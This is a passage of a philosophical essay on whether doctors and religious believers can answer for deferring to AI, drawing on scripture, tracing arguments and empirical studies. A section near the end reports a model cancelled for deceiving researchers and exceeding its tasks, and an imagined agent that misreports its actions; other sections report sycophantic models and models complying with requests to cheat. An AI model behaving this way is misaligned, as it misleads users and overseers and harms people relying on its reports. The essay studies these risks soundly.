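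Coeckelbergh's other argument concerns the people affected by a decision. Someone who lost years of freedom because of that estimate may fairly ask why, and the judge must be able to tell them. He draws on Duff, who holds in *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?* (2005) that a person is always responsible to somebody, for something. A believer answers to God and also to the people affected, and the two may need different things. God, as all three religions teach, already knows why the system classed a scan as clear, but the patient does not. Opacity is therefore a bigger problem when the doctor answers to her patient than when she answers to God, though God may well ask whether she treated the patient fairly.

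Coeckelbergh asks users of AI for less explanation than his example of the judge might suggest. He does not demand complete transparency, and he thinks people should probably not expect more from these users than from anyone else. People normally explain only what the listener needs to know. A doctor who reads a scan herself may be able to say little more than that it looked normal, and her patients accept this because she is trained. Knowing an instrument is also a matter of degree. She can know which tumours a system tends to miss without knowing how it finds the others, much as she can know when a thermometer is unreliable without being able to build one.

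Zeiser argues that deferring to an AI tool can be a problem even when the tool rarely makes errors. His example is Susan, a recruiter who uses an AI tool to rank applicants. She values diversity and team spirit and is wary of workaholics, but she cannot see how the tool weighs these things. If she follows its ranking, the choice reflects values she never endorsed, even if the tool made no factual mistake. The problem remains even if the ranking happens to match her values, because she would not know that it did.

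The doctor's system also has values built into it. Somebody decided how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one tumour, and she should find out what they decided before she adopts its verdicts. The believer is worse off, because a chatbot that tells him the loan is permissible may have followed a lenient school of law, a strict one, or a mixture of several, and he might not accept that choice if he knew about it. Each of them could defend trusting the source only if they knew what it was designed to achieve.

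### Choosing an adviser

A defender of answerable deference can now offer an argument to match the one above:

1. Choosing whom to trust, and on what, is something a person does for reasons.
2. The person can state those reasons, and others can judge whether they were good enough.
3. If the adviser turns out to be wrong, the person is to blame if the choice was careless, and has a defence if it was not.
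4. Therefore, a person who defers can give an account, and can deserve blame.

The third step needs a way to connect a present harm to an earlier choice, which philosophers call tracing. Duff's driver is a simple example. Suppose his steering really did fail, so that he could do nothing by the time the car swerved. If he had never had the car checked, the owner of the parked car would still blame him, while accepting that he could not have steered away. Duff similarly says it is unjust to convict a man of the English offence of being drunk on a highway if the police carried him there, unless he had chosen to get drunk in the first place.

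Tracing also explains how a doctor can be at fault for an error she could not have caught. If she accepts a system's finding on a rare cancer without asking whether anyone had tested the system on rare cancers, she is like the driver who skipped his checks, and her ignorance is culpable in Aquinas's sense. Zeiser notes that someone who relied on an opaque system may be unable to justify a decision and still deserve blame for negligence.

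The method works only if the person could have foreseen the risk at the earlier time. Everybody knows that neglected steering can fail, but it is less clear what a layman should have known about a chatbot in the first months after its release. This becomes much clearer once muftis have warned him about it.

A few writers would assign some of the blame to the machine. In The Conversation's *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem*, David Danks and Mike Kirby borrow the medieval distinction between the intellect, which works out the options, and the will, which picks one. If a self-driving taxi hits a pedestrian while doing exactly what its developers specified, they hold the developers responsible. If it meets a crosswalk painted in an unusual way and picks an option nobody expected, they attribute this to something like a will and conclude that the taxi is responsible. They say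 they disagree with each other about what should follow. Even if the taxi were responsible, the company would still have to explain why it sent the taxi out. The taxi's responsibility would not excuse the company, just as the misleaders in Quran 16:25 do not excuse their followers.

A person also has only one good reason to adopt an AI's verdict, which is that the verdict is likely to be right. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) considers, without endorsing it, the view that only something capable of moral responsibility can have real authority. If so, an AI that issues instructions is like a small girl ordering her older siblings about. They may play along, but they have no duty to obey. A Christian who follows church leaders can say that he owed them obedience, but nobody can say this of a chatbot.

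The doctor may trust the system because her hospital tested it, and the hospital may have trusted a regulator. She can defer to others about the system's reliability too, but at some point she has to decide for herself whom to believe. So nobody can hand over all their judgment, because deciding to hand it over takes judgment. This partly supports the no-delegation reading, but it does not show that she must judge the scan herself.

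### One choice and thousands of decisions

Tracing is easy when there is one car and one crash, but harder when a hospital lets a system clear 20,000 scans a year on one doctor's signature. At the invented error rate used earlier, fifty in every thousand, about a thousand of those patients would get a wrong diagnosis. The doctor has never heard of most of them. A no-delegation reader might say that her single decision to sign cannot serve as her account for all of them.

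She can reply that people often answer for policies. A head teacher who hires a bus company answers for every journey the children take, without being expected to drive the bus. Duff notes that English law holds parents responsible for a child's truancy, and explains that people answer afterwards for whatever it was their job to look after. If the doctor's job was to look after all 20,000 scans, she should have taken great care in deciding to use the system, certainly more than she would give to any one patient. She must be able to say why she accepted about a thousand errors, which kinds of patient they affected and what the alternative was.

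The reply also depends on whether she made only one choice. If she receives results every month and could stop using the system, she chooses again each month. If she signed in January and never revisited the decision, the objection succeeds.

The argument that answering for oneself requires judging for oneself is strongest where machines act too fast for anyone to step in. Coeckelbergh mentions automated missile defence and high-frequency trading, where the question "Why?" always comes too late. He suggests that society should reflect on whether to allow so much automation there. Somebody can still defend the policy of using a missile defence system, but nobody decided on a particular launch, so nobody can give reasons for it beyond the policy.

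In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka objects that predictions from large datasets treat people as "kinds", when a person facing a life-changing decision deserves a judgment about their own case. This objection has less force in the doctor's case, because she too reads a scan by comparing it with others she has seen. But she might notice that a patient is frightened about a symptom, which a system that receives only the scan cannot do. Letting a system act without review is therefore easiest to defend for decisions that closely resemble each other, and even then only if unusual cases can still be referred to a person.

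### Losing the ability to notice errors

A doctor who adopts the system's verdicts for five years may forget how to read a difficult scan. She would still sign the reports, but her signature would no longer mean much. Susienka doubts that people given the power to overrule an AI will use it often, because they are under pressure to conform. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who fears that such people will become "moral crumple zones", absorbing the blame for systems they only partly control.

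This is a serious objection, because people can answer for their deference only if somebody notices when trust has become misplaced. Rehman and Khalid fear that people will lose the capacity for serious judgment. That loss would then make it harder for people to account for themselves to God, since someone who can't tell good grounds from bad ones can say little about whether their own were good.

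However, a defender of answerable deference can agree that the doctor would be wrong to let her skill fade. If she later misses something she would once have caught, she is to blame for having stopped practising, just as a driver is to blame for having stopped checking his steering. So the answerable-deference reading already includes a duty to stay competent, without needing a ban on deferring.

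The doctor must stay able to notice when the system has gone wrong, which is often easier than doing its work. A passenger can tell that a train is late without knowing how to drive it. Besides checking the system's record against biopsy results, the doctor could read a random sample of scans each week before she sees its findings. This would keep her in practice and let her see whether the system had started to miss things.

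*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) offers another solution, arguing that people should count an AI's output as one reason among all their evidence and not simply let it replace their judgment. One claimed advantage is that users stay engaged and lose their expertise more slowly. This is sensible for a doctor who has time to do it, but it is closer to weighing advice than to deferring, and it would not help her with the scans she never sees.

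The believer has fewer ways to notice errors. He never had the skill to analyse a loan contract under Islamic law, so he cannot lose it, but he can test the chatbot only by comparing its answers with a scholar's. If he stops talking to scholars because the chatbot is more convenient, he can no longer check its answers.

### Acts that nobody else can do

Some things, such as repentance, cannot be delegated, however good the delegate is. If a man cheats his brother and then has an AI agent send an apology and return the money, he has repaired some of the damage. But he has not repented if he felt nothing and never thought about what he did. Sincere conviction cannot be delegated either, including the persuasion in one's own mind that Paul asks for in Romans 14.

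Rehman and Khalid give the Islamic version of this point. They quote the hadith that "Actions are only by intentions" and another that tells a believer to worship God as though he could see God. They add that classical writers such as al-Ghazali did not assume that a person was reliable merely because he kept the rules. He also had to examine and correct himself, a practice called *muhasabah*. Nobody can do this for another person, and neither can a machine, even if it sends him a perfect list of his faults every evening.

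A defender of answerable deference should accept that nobody can repent for someone else, because repentance consists partly in a change in the person who repents. But if a scan is clear, that finding is just as useful to the patient whether it came from the doctor, a colleague or a machine. The objection shows that people must do some things themselves, but it does not show that judging scans is one of them.

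Many religious acts combine the two. A Muslim who uses a phone to find the direction of Mecca relies on a device for a fact, but the prayer is still his own. The believer with the loan could likewise rely on someone else to find out what the law is, while the intention to obey God remains his. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who argues that in a free society every statement about what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. Even a prediction that describes the law accurately cannot answer that question for someone.

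The harder cases in between are decisions that affect somebody so deeply that the person making them should take them to heart. Susienka thinks a doctor or judge must endorse an AI's recommendation for this particular person, aware of what it will mean for their life. A doctor who did not make a cancer diagnosis could still do that by adopting the finding, considering what it means for the patient and telling him herself. Susienka might still object if the doctor had made a habit of suppressing her own judgment because she assumed the AI knew best, and would certainly object to a system that discharged patients no doctor had thought about. Even so, Susienka allows that using AI for such decisions may sometimes be the best option overall, and that some people might prefer it, for example if biased officials have mistreated them.

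### Conditions for answerable deference

Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, looks for the structure of good delegation in old stories about artificial servants, such as Talos, the guardian of Greek myth, who had a limited task and a single fatal weakness. Of each one he asks what authority it had, how anyone could stop it, and who was responsible when it failed. Similar questions apply to a diagnostic system. Given the objections above, a person who defers to an AI should be able to meet these conditions:

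- She has evidence that the system is reliable on this kind of case, and it comes from somewhere better than the seller's brochure.
- She knows what the system favours when it has to trade one kind of error against another, and she can endorse that.
- She relies on it only within the limits of that evidence, and never for acts that consist in her own intention or conviction.
- Somebody who is able to recognise its mistakes keeps checking its results.
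- She can overrule it or stop using it, in practice as well as on paper.
- She can give the people affected an explanation that they could reasonably accept.

The condition about overruling can easily appear to be met when it isn't. *Don't blame me* (2026) discusses arrangements that leave a human supervisor with only a pseudo-choice, as when a system offers one suitable action and an unsuitable alternative. Such oversight is ineffective, and it would be unreasonable to hold the supervisor morally responsible, although other people may be. A doctor whose hospital disciplines her whenever she disagrees with the system is in much the same position. She may have to answer for accepting the arrangement, or for keeping quiet about it, but she can hardly answer for each diagnosis as if she had chosen it.

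The doctor could meet all of these conditions in a well-run hospital, at least for the scans whose findings she adopts and passes on to patients herself. For patients the system discharges without her knowledge, she would need much better evidence, and somebody would have to follow up with enough of them to find out what the system missed.

The believer would find it harder. He could try the chatbot on twenty questions his teacher has already answered and at least learn how often it agrees with someone he trusts. If it did well, he might rely on it for similar questions, such as what breaks a fast, but a question about the terms of a particular loan would probably be too different.

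## What changes when the AI judges better

Researchers can give the doctor evidence about her diagnostic system by comparing its answers with what patients turned out to have, or with what specialists would have done. They have no comparable test for moral advice, and they can check only some kinds of answers to religious questions.

### Medical diagnosis

If an AI working alone makes fewer mistakes than a doctor working alone, she has a good reason to use it, but not yet a reason to defer to it. She could weigh the AI's answer against her own and decide for herself, which the no-delegation reading allows. Deferring helps her patients only if the AI alone also makes fewer mistakes than a doctor who uses it this way.

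*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two fully qualified physicians on 79 real cases from a Boston emergency department. Two other physicians scored the proposed diagnoses without knowing which came from the model. The model did better than both physicians, most clearly at triage, when the staff knew least about the patient. In a separate test, an early version called o1-preview answered questions about managing five written cases that an earlier study had given to doctors with and without GPT-4.

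*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, tested a closer form of teamwork. The clinician and the AI assessed the case independently, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. The AI gave the first opinion in one version, and the clinician did in the other.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered exam-style questions about skin disease. Each physician answered first, then saw the AI's answer with its sources and could change their own.

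| Study and measure | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues: exact or very close diagnosis at triage | 48% and 54% | Not tested | 66% |
| Brodeur and colleagues: median score on five management cases | 34% | 41% with GPT-4 | 42% for GPT-4, 86% for o1-preview |
| *From Tool to Teammate*: diagnostic accuracy | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues: correct answers | 71% | 83% | 88% |

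The 88% is a calculation from Chanda and colleagues' counts, which imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions.

Doctors did better with AI than without it in all three comparisons that tested both. It is less clear how much they lost by keeping the final decision. With GPT-4 they lost about one point. In *From Tool to Teammate* the gap between the teams and the AI alone was not statistically significant, though a trial of this size could easily miss a real difference of a few points. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study would have gained about five points by always adopting the AI's answer. Brodeur and colleagues did not let doctors use o1-preview, so their study does not show how a doctor with that model would have scored.

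The most recent trial found a larger role for the AI's own judgment. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test built from real requests that general physicians had sent to specialists. Panels of physicians rated 4,249 possible actions by how much each would help or harm the patient. A later version of the paper adds a trial from April 2026, in which 101 American physicians each wrote treatment plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. They did better with AI, but still worse than many AI systems alone. Transcripts showed that physicians often left out valuable suggestions the AI had made.

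Full deference was not the best policy in that trial either. If the physicians had kept their own plans and added everything the AI recommended, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the AI did as they used it, because the physicians and the AI each noticed things the other missed.

An automated grader scored these plans strictly, so a physician could lose marks for not writing down something obvious. But it agreed with human physicians about as closely as they agreed with each other. The larger limitation is that all four studies used written cases, and none involved reading a chest scan. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review of similar trials, warns surgeons that good results on written cases and simulated consultations do not show how well AI assistance works in actual surgical care. The doctor in the running example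 would need results for her own system, on scans from patients like hers.

### Moral advice

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas without knowing that an AI had written some of it. The raters judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. In a companion study, 501 American adults rated moral explanations from the older GPT-3.5 slightly above those of other people.

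In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) asked people how useful they found Appiah's and GPT-4's advice on twenty dilemmas from the same column. The raters included a small expert panel of academics, four pastors and a rabbi. When the panel had to choose between the two without knowing the source, they picked the AI's advice 55.5% of the time, nearly as often as raters overall (57%). The panel was too small to show a real preference.

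These studies measured what readers thought of the advice. A reader who marks an answer "correct" is saying that they agree with it, and people can agree with bad advice, especially if it is well written. GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which could explain part of its advantage.

Flattery is a bigger problem. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, collected 2,000 accounts of personal conflicts from an online forum whose members had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, eleven AI models told the writer he or she was not in the wrong in 51% of these cases. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who got flattering answers became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated those answers higher in quality. A believer who chose his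 moral adviser by such ratings could end up with one that made him less likely to repent.

Consistency is easier to test than correctness, and the models in these studies often lacked it. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked GPT-4o 1,000 times whether to pull a lever in the trolley problem, a standard dilemma about sacrificing one person to save several. It answered yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7%, and otherwise mostly avoided a clear answer. Another model, o1-mini, answered yes almost every time, which is consistent but may still be wrong. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers.

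Researchers can't mark an AI's moral answers against a key, because ethicists disagree about both cases and principles. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from one medical ethicist's verdicts. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it predicted what its own trainer would advise. But many moral questions have answers that nearly everybody accepts, and an AI could be more reliable on those than a person who is angry or has something to gain. The ratings give a believer a reason to read an AI's moral advice, but they don't show that he may adopt it unexamined.

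### Religious questions

Religious law is easier to test, because jurists wrote their rulings down. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 10,013 multiple-choice questions about the Quran, hadith and Islamic law. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 93.8%. Many questions test recall, such as which chapter a verse comes from or which word is missing from a hadith. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 94.6% on the Quran but only 72.7% on law, so a believer could learn little from its Quran score about how well it answers legal questions.

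Open questions about law were much harder. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 718 items from seven schools of law. The best model answered about 68% correctly, and about 21% of its answers contained invented material. Results were among the worst on tasks that needed exact knowledge of a text, such as listing the conditions of a contract, with rates of invention as high as 73%. The believer's question about his loan depends on this kind of knowledge.

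Six of the nine models also accepted the false assumption in more than 40% of the questions that contained one. If the believer asked why scholars allow a kind of interest that they actually forbid, many of these models might have given him reasons why it is allowed.

A tool built for the purpose can avoid some of these faults. *Ansari* (Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) describes an Islamic assistant that searches the Quran, hadith collections and a legal encyclopedia before answering. It averaged 94.2% on IslamicMMLU and challenged 96.1% of the false assumptions in IslamicLegalBench. But it answered only 64.5% of IslamicLegalBench correctly, and only 43.6% of the moderately difficult tasks, which include listing contract conditions. Its developers also admit that it leans towards the Shafi'i school, one of four that Sunni Muslims regard as equally valid. A Muslim who follows another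 school could therefore receive a ruling that is correct in the Shafi'i school but not in their own.

A layman may also be safer with a less accurate tool if it declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) tested models on rulings from the four Sunni schools and found that GPT-4o was the most accurate, but Gemini and the Arabic model Fanar were better at declining.

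Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, scored 20 models about 17 points lower by Christian criteria than by pluralistic ones. Their test measures how well an answer fits a Christian worldview, not its accuracy. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (2026), which explicitly does not endorse AI as a pastoral authority, scores models on 120 doctrinal and pastoral scenarios, including some where the model should send the person to a human being. All 14 models did better with structured instructions than without them.

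To show that a chatbot judges better, researchers would have to compare it with the person who would otherwise decide. The closest evidence comes from Ansari, which scored 80% and 78% on exams that an Islamic institute in Chicago had written for human students. These scores suggest that it knows more than most laymen. But a believer can also ask a mufti, and nobody in these studies gave muftis the same questions. The scores are for models from 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones may do better. Even a perfect score would mostly show that a model knew what the jurists had written, not that it could apply their rulings to one man's finances.

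### A thousand patients

These figures for the doctor's case are invented and replace those used earlier. Out of 1,000 patients, the doctor misdiagnoses 100 when working alone and 70 when she reviews the AI's finding before deciding. The AI alone misdiagnoses 40.

Now suppose that 25 of the AI's 40 errors are among 50 patients with old lung scars, and that the doctor would be wrong about only 5 of those patients. The AI makes its other 15 errors among the remaining 950 patients. If the doctor judges the scarred patients herself and lets the AI decide for everyone else, the total falls to 15 + 5 = 20 errors.

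| Policy | Errors | No-delegation reading | Answerable-deference reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 100 | She has judged for herself, and answers for any careless reading | She answers for her readings and for leaving the AI unused |
| Doctor reviews the AI | 70 | The same, provided she makes up her own mind each time | She answers for her decisions, including those where she overruled a correct AI |
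| AI alone | 40 | She has failed to judge 1,000 patients, including the 960 with a right diagnosis | She answers for trusting the AI with everyone, including patients with scars |
| AI, except for scarred patients | 20 | She has failed to judge 950 patients | She answers for where she drew the line, for trusting the AI on one side of it, and for her own readings on the other |

On the no-delegation reading, she breaks her duty 950 times under the policy with the fewest errors, but need not break it at all under the policy with the most. A no-delegation reader can soften this by recommending that she review the AI's work, which prevents 30 of the 100 errors and still leaves every judgment to her. But the policy with the fewest errors still results in 50 fewer errors than this review policy.

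On the answerable-deference reading, the numbers matter, but she answers for more than the numbers. If she lets the AI decide for everyone, her defence depends on what she could have known about scarred lungs. If the hospital's test report had given only the total, she would have seen an error rate of 4% and had no obvious cause for alarm. But if the report listed the scarred patients separately and she never read that page, she is to blame for not knowing, and she must answer for the 20 errors that a better rule would have prevented.

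The patients with scars could reasonably complain even though the hospital's overall record had improved. The doctor would have misdiagnosed 5 of them, and the AI would have misdiagnosed 25. She can't answer them by pointing out that other patients did better.

### Why an average does not settle one case

An average error rate depends on which patients it covers. Suppose the doctor moves to a mining town where a quarter of her patients have scarred lungs. Among every 1,000 patients, the AI would make 125 errors on the 250 with scars and about 12 on the other 750, or 137 in all. The doctor errs on one patient in ten whether they have scars or not, so she would still make 100. The AI would then be less accurate than she is, although it was much more accurate at her previous hospital and neither of them has changed.

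The same difficulty arises with a single patient. Suppose the AI's error rate is 4% for all patients but 50% for those with scarred lungs. For a man with scarred lungs, the second figure is plainly the one to use. But the doctor could keep narrowing the group, perhaps to men under forty with scarred lungs who once kept pigeons, and the record might contain only two of them. She has to decide which differences matter and whether there are enough cases to learn from, so even a doctor who defers a great deal needs medical judgment.

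She could also make too many exceptions. Nearly every patient is unusual in some way, so if she overrules the AI whenever someone seems unusual, she is back to reviewing its work and making 70 errors. She would do better to decide in advance which kinds of patient she will take herself, and then use biopsy results to check that she does better with them than the AI does.

Doctors often judge a particular AI answer by the evidence that comes with it. This usually helped the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study, who were more likely to correct their mistakes when they thought a cited source supported the AI's answer. But it also misled them. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their correct answer 15 times out of 23 if a source seemed to support the AI, and 2 times out of 25 if none did. Overall, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to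 wrong ones. Their accuracy improved on average, but a patient whose doctor gave up a right answer would have been worse off.

### Capable systems that deceive or exceed their instructions

Accuracy tests measure whether a system's answers are right, not whether it reports truthfully on what it did or stays within its assigned task. A more capable system can find more ways to finish a task, including some that its user never authorised, and its false reports may be harder to detect.

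A case from September 2026 shows that these qualities do not always occur together. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI had planned to release in October. Observers expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help, but in internal tests the model tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, explained that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authority and one on reporting its actions.

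OpenAI found the problem before the release, so the case also shows that testing can work. But a test of medical or legal knowledge would not have revealed it.

This matters more for delegation than for asking advice. An AI agent running the believer's finances might know the law on interest better than any mufti and still take out a loan he had told it to avoid, then report that it had followed his instructions. He would defend his reliance on the agent by citing its good record, but that is a poor defence if the agent wrote the record itself. He would need bank statements or other evidence that the agent could not alter. The doctor likewise needs biopsy results directly from the laboratory, not through the diagnostic system.

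### Refusing a better judge

If the doctor knows that the AI would make 40 errors where she would make 100, and she still reads every scan alone, 60 more patients will get a wrong diagnosis. A defender of answerable deference can argue that she must answer for those 60 errors, because refusing to rely on the AI is as much a choice as relying on it.

Christians can find support for this in James 4:17, where James calls it sin when a person "knoweth to do good, and doeth it not". He has just rebuked merchants for planning next year's profits as though they controlled the future, so he was hardly thinking of expert advice. But he words this as a general rule, and it plainly means that people can sin by failing to act. The rule applies only to someone who knows what is good, so a doctor who has never heard of the system's record does not break it, unless she avoided finding out.

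In the parable of the talents (Matthew 25:14-30), a master blames a servant for failing to hand money to people who would have done better with it than he did. The master leaves money with three servants and goes abroad. Two trade with it and double it. The third is afraid of losing his share, so he buries it and returns every coin when the master comes back to settle accounts. The Greek word for this account is *logos*, as in Romans 14:12. The master condemns him although he has lost nothing, and tells him that he should at least have put the money with the bankers, who would have paid interest.

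One line of a parable is too little to support a rule about AI. Jesus tells the parable to prepare his followers for his return, and depositing the money with the bankers is only the least the servant could have done. The master praises the two servants who did the work themselves, and he uses identical words for both although one earned more than twice as much as the other. This suggests that he cares more about faithfulness than about the size of the return. Even so, the parable is hard to reconcile with the idea that a person can always satisfy God by refusing to hand a task over.

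Jewish law has a closer parallel. Leviticus 19:16 forbids people to stand idly by when a neighbour's life is in danger, and the Talmud (Sanhedrin 73a) infers that someone who cannot carry out a rescue alone must go to the trouble of hiring others. The duty is to get the drowning man out of the water, even if someone else has to do it. The Muslim companions who told the wounded traveller to wash were also at fault for an omission, since Muhammad blamed them for failing to ask.

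Some evidence suggests that inaction does harm in medicine. Wu and colleagues included an imaginary adviser who always recommended doing nothing. That advice could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI models. More than 80% of the models' severe errors were omissions. This only partly supports the argument, because a doctor who refuses to use AI still acts. The physicians who worked without AI are a fairer comparison, and they did worse than those who had it.

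A no-delegation reader has a good reply. James condemns people who fail to do what they know is good, but the dispute is over whether deferring is good. Some duties do not depend on results. A juror who has promised to weigh the evidence may not sleep through the trial and then copy a computer's verdict, even if the computer is right more often than juries are. A man can't fulfil a promise to visit his dying mother by sending a nurse who is better company. If judging a patient's case is a duty of this kind, as the Vatican seems to think about treatment decisions, then the extra errors are a sad result of doing what is right and don't prove that the doctor did wrong.

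The reply also avoids a conclusion few believers would accept. If refusing a better judge were always a sin, a person might have to let a machine choose their career or spouse as soon as it could predict their happiness more accurately than they could. People are usually free to make such decisions badly, at least when they bear most of the consequences themselves.

But the patient bears most of the harm from a less accurate reading, and the doctor's duty is easier to identify than the duties in the other cases. The mother wants her son, and the accused has a right to jurors who have listened, but the patient comes to find out whether he has cancer. He would probably prefer the reading more likely to be right over the doctor's own, provided that she still looked after him. A no-delegation reader who insists on the doctor's own reading has to explain whom the duty serves. It could be a duty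 to God alone, but none of the verses about giving an account says that God wants doctors to read scans unaided to their patients' detriment.

A doctor can be at fault for refusing to defer if she has good evidence that the AI does better on patients like this one, can check that it keeps doing so, and would make more errors by reviewing its findings herself than by adopting them. If a doctor who reviews the AI's findings does as well as the AI alone, she may keep the judgment for herself with a clear conscience, though she would still be wrong to ignore the AI altogether.

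The believer with the loan is in a different position. He has no good evidence that a chatbot judges the terms of his contract better than a mufti would, and if he refuses to follow the chatbot, he can still ask a mufti. He would be at fault only if he refused to ask anyone and signed the contract anyway.

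## Whether people who delegate still hold themselves responsible

The answerable-deference reading assumes that a doctor who adopts an AI system's verdicts will still see trusting it as her own choice. If people usually stop feeling responsible once a machine takes over, few of them will check its record, and the reading will be hard to follow in practice even if it is correct.

Psychologists and economists can test how people behave and feel when they delegate, and which safeguards help, but not what God requires. They also cannot determine whether a person who feels no responsibility is free of it, since people can wrongly feel blameless.

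### Dice, taxes and vague goals

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on cheating and delegation. In the first, 597 Americans watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so anyone who reported ten sixes gained an extra 25 cents.

One group did its own reporting of the die rolls. Everyone else had to leave the reporting to a simple computer program, which they instructed in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each number on the die. Others trained the program by choosing a set of example reports that were honest, sometimes inflated or all sixes. The rest set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

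| Method of reporting | Participants | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant reports the rolls | 152 | Every report matches the roll | About 95% |
| Program follows the participant's rules | 142 | Every rule matches the roll | About 75% |
| Program learns from examples the participant chose | 150 | Choosing the honest examples | About 50% |
| Program pursues a goal the participant set | 153 | Setting the dial fully to accuracy | About 15% |

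A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants in the three program groups choose whether to delegate. About half of each group delegated, and they were honest at almost the same rates as in the first experiment.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that people are uncomfortable seeing themselves as cheats. A person who writes rules has to tell the program to report a one as a six, which is explicitly an order to lie. A person who uses the dial only has to set it toward profit, and the program determines which rolls to misreport. He can then tell himself and others that he never told it to cheat.

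The believer in the running example could do the same with his finances. Suppose he tells an AI agent to keep his monthly payments as low as possible, and it takes out a loan that his religion forbids. He never asked for a forbidden loan, but he chose an instruction that didn't mention interest, and on the answerable-deference reading he must explain why.

Vagueness probably isn't the whole explanation, because honesty also fell among people who wrote explicit rules, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, which made the people who used it look worse, although the main findings held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported rolls instead. Some participants may also have taken the "maximize profit" label on the dial as the experimenters' permission to cheat. The researchers asked people how guilty and responsible they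 felt, but found no clear pattern in the answers. The experiments show that people cheated more through a program than in person, but the explanation remains an inference.

People usually instruct today's AI agents in ordinary language. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human agent and for a chatbot. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, a share similar to that with explicit rules. There was no clear evidence that people asked for more cheating from the chatbot than from the human.

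Human and AI agents differed much more. The researchers recruited 975 people as agents and paid them extra for doing what the instructions intended, but about half still refused when asked to report all sixes. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Newer models may behave differently.

The fourth study used a tax task instead of dice. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of what they declared in tax, which went to the Red Cross. The researchers analysed instructions from 695 people, who on average intended a human agent to declare 85% of their income and a machine 83%. When the instructions were to declare nothing, the AI models again complied far more often than people did, though less often than with the dice.

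An old plea in the Jewish law of agency is that the sender never expected the agent to obey. That plea has some basis when someone tells a person to cheat, because many people refuse, but very little when the same order goes to a machine that nearly always complies.

Köbis and colleagues also tested safeguards. General reminders about honesty worked well on GPT-4, but in the dice task the other three models usually kept cheating unless the user's instructions ended with an outright ban on misreporting the rolls. Such a ban works only if someone has foreseen the specific wrong. A believer can do this by telling his agent never to accept a loan that charges interest, and he then loses the excuse that his instructions were vague.

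Another safeguard is to let people do the task themselves. After trying both this and delegating in the third and fourth studies, 74% of participants said they would prefer to do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

### How responsible people feel

Giving to charity is a cleaner test than dice, because nobody profits from delegating. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, ran two experiments with 5,639 people. By default, a donation paid for a mosquito net for one child. Participants could keep that default, switch the donation to vitamin A supplements for seven children, or delegate the choice. Half could delegate to another participant and half to an AI, and the researchers didn't say how either would decide.

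In the first experiment, mostly with students in Karlsruhe, 17% of participants delegated when they could delegate to an AI, and about 7% when they could delegate to a person. In the second, with representative samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 28% and 18%. People who delegated rated their responsibility about three-quarters of a point lower on a five-point scale than people who decided for themselves, and this gap was about a quarter of a point wider when they delegated to an AI than to a person.

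These ratings don't prove that delegating reduced anyone's sense of responsibility, since people who felt less responsible to begin with may have been more willing to delegate. A drop of about a point also doesn't mean that the people who delegated felt no responsibility.

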